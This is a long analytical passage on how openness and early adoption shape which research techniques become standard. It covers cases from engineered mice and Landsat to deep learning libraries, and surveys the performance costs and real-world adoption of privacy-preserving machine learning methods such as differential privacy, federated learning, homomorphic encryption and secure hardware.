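In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two technologies for engineering laboratory mice. Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer or other diseases, while the Cre-lox method lets researchers turn off a gene in one tissue only. A university that wanted a licence had to report its progress to DuPont every year and promise the company revenue from any resulting product. Engineering a new mouse instead took at least 18 months. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH persuaded DuPont to let academics use both technologies under a simple, free licence. Nothing changed for knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene altogether, because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent on them.

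*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 2,171 articles that each introduced a new mouse, including 130 about Onco or Cre-lox mice. After the agreements improved access to Onco and Cre-lox mice, citations to those 130 articles rose by 30 percent relative to the rest. Citations from senior authors who had not cited the same mouse before rose by 38 percent, but the increase among those who had was too small to distinguish from chance. The citing papers also had 26 percent more subject keywords that were new for that mouse. New keywords normally become rarer as an article ages, but the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows that they increased for the Onco and Cre-lox articles after the agreements.

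Openness therefore brought in new people, who took the research in new directions, and it doesn't seem to have discouraged toolmakers. In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

These mice are also the closest of the three cases to a contest between techniques. Knock-out mice were already open, so Onco and Cre-lox mice gained ground when they were freed from restrictions that Knock-out mice did not have. If some researchers switched from Knock-out mice, the 30 percent overstates how much research openness added, but Onco and Cre-lox mice still gained relative to Knock-out mice. Being open from the start is only one possible reason that Knock-out mice account for as many as 1,895 of the articles, because the techniques do different jobs.

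Openness had an even larger effect on the use of cell cultures. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) studied biological resource centres, which store living cells and microbes, check their identity and supply them to any scientist. Sometimes a centre takes over a whole collection for reasons unrelated to how much scientists use it. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, they compared 108 articles whose materials had moved to the largest American centre with 108 similar articles whose materials had not. Moving the materials raised citations by 57 to 135 percent, depending on the calculation.

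The increase was about 40 percent in the first years after the move and more than 125 percent after ten. By contrast, Myers found that the effect of a targeted NIH grant on a scientist's direction faded within five years. However, the centre was still supplying the cells after ten years, so the increase reflects continuing access rather than support that had ended.

Some of the gain probably came from the centre's checks. Biologists had learned that dozens of widely used cell lines were contaminated with the vigorous HeLa line, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Citations also rose more for articles in lesser-known journals, where readers had less reason to trust the original work. A funder of privacy methods might similarly achieve more by paying someone to test and maintain the code than by only requiring its release. Furman and Stern roughly estimate that depositing materials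 produces about three to more than ten times as many citations per dollar as funding new research.

They also tested whether the newly available materials drew attention away from similar ones. Citations to related articles by the same authors rose, which is evidence against simple displacement. But an author's other materials usually belong to the same line of research, so we can infer little about competition from this result. Testing whether openness decides which technique wins would require following competing materials from other laboratories.

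Cheaper data can have a similar effect. From 1985 to 1995 a private operator sold images from NASA's Landsat satellites for $4,400 each and prohibited buyers from sharing them. The US government then took the programme back, lowered the price to $2,500 and allowed scientists to share images freely. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with few good pictures, so cheaper access could do less for research on them. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, used these places as a comparison group and found that publications about well-covered places tripled relative to it, although the average was only 0.15 publications per place per year.

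Scientists new to Landsat introduced 3,982 study locations after 1995, compared with 1,965 for those who had used it before. The newcomers also used more new words per paper (2.49 against 1.73). These comparisons are descriptive, so they are weaker evidence than the estimate for publications, but they agree with the results for mice.

Landsat images became free online only in 2008. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* credits that change with encouraging similar policies elsewhere, including in Europe's Copernicus programme. This shows how a technique can lose the advantage of being open when its rivals open up too.

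### ImageNet and free software

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection that grew to more than 14 million labelled pictures. Anyone could use it with any method, and older approaches won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011. Deep learning took over after Hinton's group won in 2012. It benefited more from the data because deep networks could learn their own visual features from a million examples, while the older systems relied heavily on features that engineers had designed by hand. GPUs also contributed, so it is hard to know how much of deep learning's success came from the data.

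Large open datasets could help differential privacy in the same way, because the noise that protects each person reduces accuracy less when the data include more people. But nobody can simply publish the data that most need protection, such as medical records. Researchers therefore often test private training on public image datasets, where ordinary training is more accurate and has no privacy disadvantage.

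Openness can help a standard emerge without deciding which one, as happened with free software for deep learning. Google released the deep learning library TensorFlow in 2015, and it soon became the most popular. Facebook released PyTorch just over a year later, and by about 2020 most researchers had moved to it, largely because they found PyTorch code easier to write and debug. Both libraries were free, so openness can't explain why researchers chose PyTorch. But it did make switching easier, because a research group could try PyTorch without paying or asking permission.

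The field then converged again, because researchers who build on other people's published code save time by using the same library. In 2019, the Japanese company behind Chainer, a third free library, stopped developing it and adopted PyTorch. Free packages that produce after-the-fact explanations have become standard tools partly because sharing tools saves researchers time in the same way.

### Open weights and interpretability research

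Mechanistic interpretability depends on openness more than most fields, because researchers have to read and change the numbers inside a model, and an online service usually returns little more than text. A researcher who has the weights can run a model on two slightly different sentences, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in stages in 2019, became a standard subject for such experiments. Its smallest version runs on a laptop. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between words.

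Later releases removed other obstacles. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of models with copies saved at 154 points during training, along with the training data. Researchers can use it to study when an ability appears, which they can't do with the final weights alone. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that separate a model's internal activity into features people can sometimes recognise. Training them takes a lot of computing power. Because these are already trained, Google's Gemma 2 models take much less computing power to study than models without them. Google extended the project to Gemma 3 in December 2025. Researchers can also study newer open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

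These releases create increasing returns, but mainly for particular models. A researcher may choose GPT-2 or Gemma because other people have already built tools for it and published findings to compare with. That could lock the field into studying a few models without making people who deploy models more likely to use an interpretable method. Open weights also make it easier to use a model as a black box, and many people who download one have no interest in its internals.

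Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that many experiments can't support valid conclusions without information that is currently available only for open-weight models. This is a good argument that access limits which questions researchers can answer, but it doesn't measure how much access changes which questions they choose. Murray and colleagues measured this for mice, but no well-known study has done so for model weights. Such a study would need a sudden change in access. One candidate is the 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama model, about a week after Meta had offered it only to approved researchers. But Llama was also unusually capable for its size, so a surge of papers about it would not by itself show the effect of openness.

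Developers can still do interpretability research on models whose weights they keep closed. In 2025 Anthropic traced some of the computations inside its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku, then helped release tools for similar work on open models. Keeping weights closed mainly prevents outsiders from repeating the experiments or running their own.

### When openness tips a contest

In the earlier illustration of Arthur's model, each adopter values their favourite technique at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technique adds 0.1 to its value. Suppose both techniques cost 1 to use. Making both free raises every payoff by 1, so each technique still has a 50 percent chance of winning.

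If A is free while B's owner still charges 1, B-lovers prefer B by only 1, so they switch to A once it leads by 11, instead of 21. A-lovers prefer A by 3 and switch to B only once A trails by 31. A's chance of winning from an even start is therefore 31/42, or about 74 percent, the same as if a funder had bought ten adoptions. If B costs more than 2, everyone chooses A from the beginning.

B's owner can respond by making B free. If A leads by 20 or less at that point, B-lovers go back to choosing B and either technique can still win. Once A leads by 21, it is too late for making B free to work. So openness can decide which technique wins if one is open while its rival stays closed for long enough.

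Openness rarely gives privacy-preserving and interpretable methods an advantage over ordinary training, which is already free to use. Publishing their code mostly removes a barrier to using them, as the NIH agreements did for Onco and Cre-lox mice. Openness may matter more when devices must follow the same rules to work together, because a closed design would be harder for everyone to adopt. The openly published contact-tracing protocol of 2020 is one example.

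Openness can also make a lead more or less valuable. Users of open code can fix faults themselves, which may increase *r*, the benefit that each adopter brings to the next. But rivals can copy many of the fixes. If a share *s* of each benefit also goes to the rival, a lead of *L* adopters is worth

*r × (1 − s) × L*

instead of *r × L*. If half of each benefit spills over, the effect is the same as halving *r*, which in the earlier example cut the funder's chance of winning from 86 to 68 percent. If everything spills over, the lead is worth nothing.

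The effect of publication therefore depends on what the funder publishes. Publishing well-tested code that calculates how much privacy a training run has used up mainly helps the private method, because such code, unlike a general speedup, is of little use to anyone training without privacy.

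## How privacy-preserving methods work and what they cost

Premise 4 depends partly on how much performance people give up for privacy. Secure hardware slows a language model by a few percent, while homomorphic encryption can make one about 100,000 times slower. But the fastest method can't simply replace the others, because they protect against different people.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
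|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Whether any one record was in the training data | Anyone who uses or inspects the model | The raw data, to whoever trains the model |
| Federated learning | The raw data | The organisation coordinating the training | Whatever the shared updates reveal |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data during computation | The computer's operator | Whatever the decrypted result reveals |
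| Secure hardware | Data during computation | The computer's operator | Whatever the result reveals, and everything if someone breaks the chip |

### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on patient records and publish it without revealing anything about a particular patient. Differential privacy requires the hospital to train the model so that the result would have been almost as likely without that patient's record.

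Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* a training procedure with some randomness in it, and *S* any set of possible results. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*,

*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ*

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e^ε*, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patient's record was in the data, studying the model can raise that to at most 62 percent when ε is 0.5, 88 percent when ε is 2, and 99.97 percent when ε is 8 (ignoring δ). These are worst-case limits, and real attackers usually learn much less.

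Private gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee. It repeats five steps:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
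4. Adjust the model's weights using the noisy average.
5. Add the privacy spent in this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Clipping limits how far one example can pull the model, and the noise hides whatever pull remains.

Much of the advance in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) was a tighter bound on the total privacy loss, ε. For the same amount of noise and 100 passes over the data, the best earlier calculation gave an ε of 9.34, and the new one gave 1.26. The training was the same, but the better proof established a much stronger privacy guarantee. Developers could therefore add less noise for the same guarantee.

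Abadi and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network reached 98.3 percent, while a private one reached 97 percent at an ε of 8 and 90 percent at an ε of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from about 80 to 73 percent at an ε of 8, even though the network had learned its early layers from other pictures that the researchers treated as public. By 2022 researchers at DeepMind had reached 81.4 percent at the same ε without using any other pictures, still well below the 96.5 percent or so that ordinary networks had reached by 2016.

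### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), not each person. In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence. But the limits add up, so someone whose address appears in five sequences has a guarantee of only ε = 10 across all five. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together where developers can tell whose data are whose, which is rarely possible with text from the web.

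The loss in performance was large. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for VaultGemma, Gemma 3 1B (an ordinary Google model of the same size), and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
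| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That comparison is fair overall but generous on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scores almost nine points higher. Privacy may account for only part of VaultGemma's gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. Even so, the gap is more than 3 points on all seven tests Google reported, so VaultGemma does not seem to have met Barez and colleagues' target of a performance loss below 3 percent.

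Training VaultGemma also took a lot of computation. Google ran 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, and each step used about 518,000 sequences. The total was about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data. Google kept the sequences short to save computation, which limits how much text the model can handle at once.

Private training needs huge batches because it adds noise to every weight. The total size of this noise grows with the square root of the number of weights and shrinks in proportion to the batch size. With VaultGemma's settings, it is about 4 percent of the clipping limit. With a batch of 1,000 and the same noise setting, it would be about 19 times the limit, too large for the model to learn anything from the examples.

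### Whether more computing power helps

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes with different amounts of noise to find the best way to use a given amount of computation. The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, it had about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion.

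In private training, more computation eventually stops helping. With 100 million people each contributing one sequence and an ε of 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations. To benefit from more computation, a developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee (a higher ε). They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Few organisations have that many users, so private training at this scale would favour the largest companies.

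The largest model in these experiments had 778 million parameters, so predictions for larger models are extrapolations, but a revised version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final training loss (a measure of its prediction errors) to within 1 percent. McKenna and colleagues also show that research can reduce the computation needed. Choosing the right model size and batch size cut it by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with the more usual choices they tested.

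### Private facts and useful facts

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one document, whether that is a secret or a useful fact that appears nowhere else. Some loss of knowledge is therefore part of the protection, and better engineering won't remove it.

The model may also fill the gap with false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The checker accepted 43 percent of VaultGemma's claims on AI topics and 52 percent of Gemma 3's. On science topics, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, which was released before those Wikipedia articles were written. The automatic checker was imperfect, but human reviewers of a separate set of articles also found more false claims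 from a privately trained model.

Ramesh and colleagues trained the much smaller original GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to find out how often a fact must recur for the model to learn it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass over the data. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at an ε of 13 or below, it learned nothing even with 60. A company with far more data could spread the noise over much larger batches, so these exact thresholds won't apply to every model. Still, differential privacy hides rare cases, which is a serious problem for a hospital that wants a model to learn about rare diseases.

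Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy and detected no memorised text when it tested the model on about a million samples of the training data. It detected some in every ordinary Gemma model, but less in the newer ones because it had changed how it trained them. A developer who only wants to avoid embarrassing leaks can therefore get part of the benefit without differential privacy. This makes ordinary training more competitive with differential privacy, although it still gives no privacy guarantee.

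### Cheaper forms of private training

Developers can reduce the drawbacks by applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to what the model had learned earlier, but the model may learn little that is new. After private fine-tuning at an ε of 8, the checker accepted 31.6 percent of a model's claims about recent AI products, compared with 32.9 percent before any fine-tuning and 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning also does not protect the original training data.

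Storing a separate gradient for each example also takes a lot of memory, and the usual shortcuts need more as texts get longer. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, reduce this memory use by estimating the length of each gradient. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, they used up to 40 percent less memory and matched the accuracy of standard private training. The method does not narrow the accuracy gap between private and non-private training.

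A narrower guarantee can reduce the loss of quality and training speed much further. Companies often fine-tune models on people's choices between two answers, and the choice may be sensitive even when the text of the answers is not. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects only the choice. Reversing a choice changes the gradient along a single direction, so the method adds randomness only in that direction and doesn't need to store a separate gradient for each example. The paper reports no notable loss of quality or training speed on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The method gives no protection if the text itself is private.

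Private gradient descent may also give more protection than a company needs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the method defends against someone who has the model's weights, whereas users of a deployed model often see only its outputs. A company that keeps its weights secret might accept a weaker, less demanding guarantee. That guarantee would not be enough for a model whose weights anyone can download.

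### Federated learning

In one round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of devices or institutions, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data for a while and sends back the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes, usually counting those from clients with more data more heavily, and starts the next round with the updated model.

However, these updates can reveal the raw data. Suppose one unit of a network receives two inputs, 3 and 5, and a training error of 2 passes back to it. The gradient is (6, 10) for the weights on the inputs and 2 for the unit's bias, a constant it adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. Dividing 6 and 10 by 2 recovers the private inputs. Combining the gradients of several examples in a batch makes recovery harder but not necessarily impossible.

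In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128, using only the gradient from one step of honest training. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found that image reconstruction seems improbable in modern, realistic systems. The results are compatible because the 2025 paper tested attacks that start with a guess and adjust it until its gradient matches the real one, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi solve for the data directly. Many real systems also send the combined result of several training steps, which is harder to invert than one gradient. But resistance to known attacks does not guarantee privacy, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes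 that researchers have extended gradient inversion attacks to text.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Each pair of clients shares a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel when the server sums the updates, so it can recover only the total. A developer who also wants to limit what the total reveals can add differential privacy, but this reduces accuracy.

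Communication is manageable for small models. A keyboard model with 5 million weights takes up about 10 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so a phone transfers 20 megabytes per round, counting both download and upload. A model with 1 billion weights would require each client to transfer 4 gigabytes per round unless the developer compressed the updates or trained only a small part of the model.

Uneven data can also reduce accuracy. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, each hospital's training changes the model differently, and the averaged model may suit neither. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a medical benchmark, found that federated training was usually within 1 to 1.5 percent of the accuracy of training on pooled data, but almost 7 percent less accurate on one collection of chest X-rays. In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*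 (2026), moderately uneven data reduced accuracy by about 4.5 percent on average. The loss varies with the dataset. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) found that accuracy with five clients fell from 94.7 to 93.8 percent on one small dataset and from 85.1 to 74.8 percent on another.

These comparisons assume that someone could pool the data. *Med-MMFL* calls this unrealistic in most cases, because of privacy and governance rules. If hospitals can't share records, the practical alternative to federated learning is for each to train alone on fewer patients. Federated learning may be more accurate than that, so hospitals could choose it even if it had no early lead and they had no strong preference for privacy.

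### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers that it can't read. In a simplified version of a scheme from 2010, the secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 1, the owner picks a multiple of 101 and adds a small odd number, so 707 + 5 = 712 and 505 + 7 = 512 are both encryptions of 1. To encrypt a 0, the owner adds a small even number instead. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

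A computer without the key can multiply 712 by 512 to get 364,544. The owner divides this by 101 and finds a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1, as it should be for 1 × 1. (Real keys are enormously larger, because anyone could guess this one.)

The small numbers grow during the computation, which can cause errors. If the computer multiplies the result by 712 again, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175. Because 175 is more than 101, the owner instead gets a remainder of 175 − 101 = 74, which is even, and wrongly reads the answer as 0. Modern schemes prevent such errors by periodically refreshing the encrypted numbers, and this refreshing accounts for much of the computation. The schemes are also best suited to addition and multiplication, so programmers must approximate many of the other operations in a language model.

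THOR, a system published in 2025, took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 encrypted tokens with BERT, a small language model from 2018. A GPU can do the same without encryption in a few thousandths of a second, so encryption makes the process roughly 100,000 times slower. A chatbot would be slower still, because it runs the model again for every token it writes.

Specialized chips should speed up homomorphic encryption. DARPA began funding them in 2021, and in early 2026 Intel, one of its contractors, demonstrated a chip that ran encrypted operations up to about 5,000 times faster than a server CPU. The improvement over GPUs would be much smaller, because GPUs already do this work far faster than CPUs. Homomorphic encryption is practical for small calculations on very sensitive data, but it is not close to becoming the default for language models.

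### Secure hardware

Secure hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. Users also need to know that the right program is running there, which they can check through a process called remote attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. A user's device sends the data only after checking the signature and confirming that the fingerprint matches that of a program the user trusts.

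The model does not change, so it gives the same answers. The main slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich found that language models on Nvidia's H100 GPU lost 4 to 8 percent of their throughput, and less when they processed larger batches or longer texts. Nvidia claims almost no loss for its newer Blackwell chips.

The protection has a different weakness. It depends on the chip and its manufacturer, with no mathematical proof that an attack will fail. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers. With Intel's keys, they could forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the operator of a data centre has.

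### How large a lead each method needs

Secure hardware runs the model unchanged, so it costs about the same however well the model performs. If customers value the protection at more than a few percent of their computing bill, that value already makes up for the performance gap, and the method does not need an early lead. Homomorphic encryption also leaves the model nearly unchanged, but it slows ordinary use by a factor of 100,000, which no plausible lead could offset.

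Differential privacy changes what the model learns, and it seems to reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on handwritten digits, 7 on small photographs and 28 on VaultGemma's general-knowledge test. These experiments differ in too many ways to establish a trend by themselves, but McKenna and colleagues' results give another reason to expect one. With the data and ε fixed, a private model eventually stops benefiting from more computation, while ordinary models continue to improve.

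A method with an early lead stays the default only while the benefits of that lead, such as shared tools and experience, outweigh the method's performance disadvantage. For differentially private training of general language models, that disadvantage will probably grow as computation gets cheaper, unless developers also gather more data or researchers find better methods. The benefits of an early lead would then have to grow each year too, but they probably level off, so funding one early push is unlikely to be enough.

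Private training has better prospects for fine-tuning on sensitive data that companies would otherwise leave unused. A private model then only has to be better than having no model trained on those data, which is much easier than matching the best non-private model. Google seems to be moving in this direction too. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for customers who want to tune models privately.

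## Where privacy-preserving methods became standard and where they did not

Worse performance matters less when the people choosing a method want privacy enough to accept it. Between 2017 and 2025, organisations built privacy-preserving methods into phone keyboards, the US census, contact-tracing apps, web advertising and AI services. Some of these methods reached hundreds of millions of people, and others disappeared within a few years.

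### Contact tracing

The contact-tracing apps of 2020 involved privacy engineering, not machine learning, but they put two kinds of design in direct competition. Governments wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. In most designs, each phone broadcasts changing identifiers over Bluetooth and stores the ones it receives. Under a European project called PEPP-PT, public health authorities would generate these identifiers centrally. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) points out that anyone who held the authorities' keys could then track every registered user.

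Several members of PEPP-PT formed a separate group to develop a decentralised alternative, DP-3T, and published it as open source, according to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020). A DP-3T phone derives its own identifiers from secret daily seeds. In the simplest version, a user who tests positive publishes the seeds. Every other phone then recomputes the identifiers and checks its own records for matches, so no authority learns who met whom.

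Decentralised contact tracing did not protect everyone equally well. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) objected that DP-3T revealed too much about infected users, and cited Serge Vaudenay's argument that decentralisation creates new ways to attack privacy. For example, a shopkeeper who recorded identifiers alongside camera footage could later pick out customers who had tested positive.

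DP-3T's approach won mainly because of Apple and Google. The iPhone limits what an app can do over Bluetooth in the background, which made ordinary tracing apps unreliable. In April 2020 the two companies announced an interface that lifted this limit for health authorities' apps, but they designed it for matching on the phone. *SpreadMeNot* describes their protocol as "very similar to DP-3T". Germany abandoned its plan for a centralised app that same April, and its Corona-Warn-App used the new interface, as *Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (2021) notes. Britain tested a centralised app that detected only 4 percent of iPhones, and switched to Apple and Google's interface in June. France kept a centralised design and could not use the interface.

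DP-3T's designers worked at European universities and research institutes, so public money probably paid for much of the design. Apple and Google paid to build their version into phones. Publishing DP-3T made it easier to adopt, but France and Singapore had also published centralised designs, so openness does not explain why the decentralised approach won. That approach was not used for long. Germany and England stopped sending exposure warnings in 2023, when few people still needed them.

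### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google also controls Chrome, the most widely used web browser, but it failed to establish a more private standard there. Chrome accepts third-party cookies, small files that let advertising companies recognise the same person on many websites. In 2019 Google launched the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let advertising continue with less tracking. One tool, Topics, would have Chrome work out a user's interests and share only broad categories with websites.

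Google planned to remove third-party cookies once the tools were ready. Digital rights campaigners warned that FLoC, the predecessor of Topics, would worsen discrimination, and Google dropped it. The UK's competition authority decided that the wider plan was anticompetitive. Google kept postponing the removal, and in July 2024 it announced that cookies would stay (Fortune, 2024). In April 2025 it confirmed that it would not change how they worked (Dataconomy, 2025).

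Six months later Google retired ten of the tools, including Topics. Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* cites "low levels of adoption" and industry feedback about the tools' value. Advertising companies, rather than the people who would have gained privacy, decided whether to use the tools. To switch, a company would have had to rebuild its systems to work with less precise information, while cookies still worked. Switching made sense only if cookies were about to disappear, and Google kept postponing their removal.

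Years of investment therefore produced working software that few adopted. More research might have made the tools more accurate, but it could not have given advertisers a reason to prefer less information about their audience. Apple took a simpler route and has blocked third-party cookies by default in its Safari browser since 2020. It depends much less on web advertising than Google does, so it could block them without first finding a replacement that advertisers liked.

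Google kept a few of the more widely adopted tools. One was CHIPS, according to EMARKETER's *Google's Privacy Sandbox elimination ends the quest for a cookieless Chrome*. CHIPS keeps a separate cookie for each website a person visits, so a company can't use that cookie to link the visits. Developers can use it by changing little more than one setting. This ease of use may explain its survival better than the size of Google's investment does, since Google also invested in the tools it retired.

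### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau had a much stronger reason to protect privacy, because federal law forbids it to publish data that identify anyone. Complying had become difficult by 2010, when the Bureau released about 150 billion statistics, many of them for blocks with an average of 29 residents. At the time, it protected people by swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in different places.

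Census Bureau staff tested the privacy protection of the 2010 census tables by trying to reconstruct the confidential records from them. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) reports that a small part of the tables was enough to reconstruct a record for every resident. Of these records, 91.8 percent matched the confidential ones on location, sex, approximate age, race and ethnicity. The reconstructed records had no names, but an attacker could look for names by matching the records to commercial data.

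The Bureau considered three replacements: withholding tables that described too few people, as it had until 1980, swapping many more households, or using differential privacy. Withholding tables would have removed most local detail. In an experiment on the 2010 data, differential privacy was both more accurate and more private than heavier swapping. Heavier swapping changed a county's count of children by 256 on average, compared with about 10 under differential privacy. An attacker could correctly re-identify 47 percent of the population after heavier swapping and 27 percent under differential privacy. Those percentages overstate the everyday risk because they assume an attacker with data as accurate as the Bureau's own. Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, was also defending a system whose adoption he had led.

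Research funding had helped prepare differential privacy for use by the Census Bureau. Four computer scientists introduced the method in 2006, and by 2008 the Bureau was using a variant of it for a map of commuting patterns. The National Science Foundation then supported a five-year project at Harvard on privacy tools, whose members included two of the four inventors. Members of that project asked the Bureau for money to adapt their methods to census law in *Formal Privacy Models and Title 13* (Nissim, Gasser and colleagues, 2016). The project's leader, Salil Vadhan, later advised the Bureau. Grants thus supplied methods and experts that the Bureau wanted because of its legal duty.

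Many people who used census data feared that the noise would make it useless. Alabama sued, but its case ended without stopping the release, and states drew their voting districts from the noisy data. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. The first independent evaluation, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023), found that the new system was about as accurate as the old swapping. Its errors were generally no greater than those from other causes, such as undercounting, but both systems could produce relatively large errors in places with few people.

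The method was banned despite these findings. In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks claimed that the noise had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* reports that experts told Talking Points Memo the claim was baseless. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned the addition of random noise to any of its published statistics. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), puts accuracy first and directs the Bureau to publish less detail or, as a last resort, withhold data. The ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau did not return to its previous method.

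The 2020 results remain as published, but the 2030 census will need a new system. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026, republished by Montana Public Radio), Abowd said that most people who draw voting districts would probably find the less detailed data unusable. Accounts of an August 2026 meeting with Bureau officials differ on how much data will be lost. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that the officials conceded they will be unable to publish some data, while Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that they are not discontinuing any products. Both may be right if the products continue with fewer tables. The Bureau plans to show a sample of the new approach in mid-2027, and a new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count.

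By 2026 the Bureau had software for differential privacy, experienced staff and a completed census that used the method, but one order from the department still overrode it. The method was less entrenched than that experience suggests, because the Bureau reconsiders its protections every decade. Its 2030 plan, which it approved in July 2025, already called for research into alternatives, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026).

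### Phone keyboards and large language models

Google developed federated learning largely with its own money, and its keyboard, Gboard, was one of the first products to use it. Gboard's language models suggest the next word, complete phrases and re-rank possible corrections. They learn best from what people type, much of it in private messages.

In February 2022, Google began using a Spanish next-word model in Gboard, its keyboard app, that combined federated learning with differential privacy. By June 2023, every new federated language model for Gboard had to use differential privacy, as Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) report in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*. The guarantee covers all of one user's training text, which is much broader than VaultGemma's guarantee for a single sequence.

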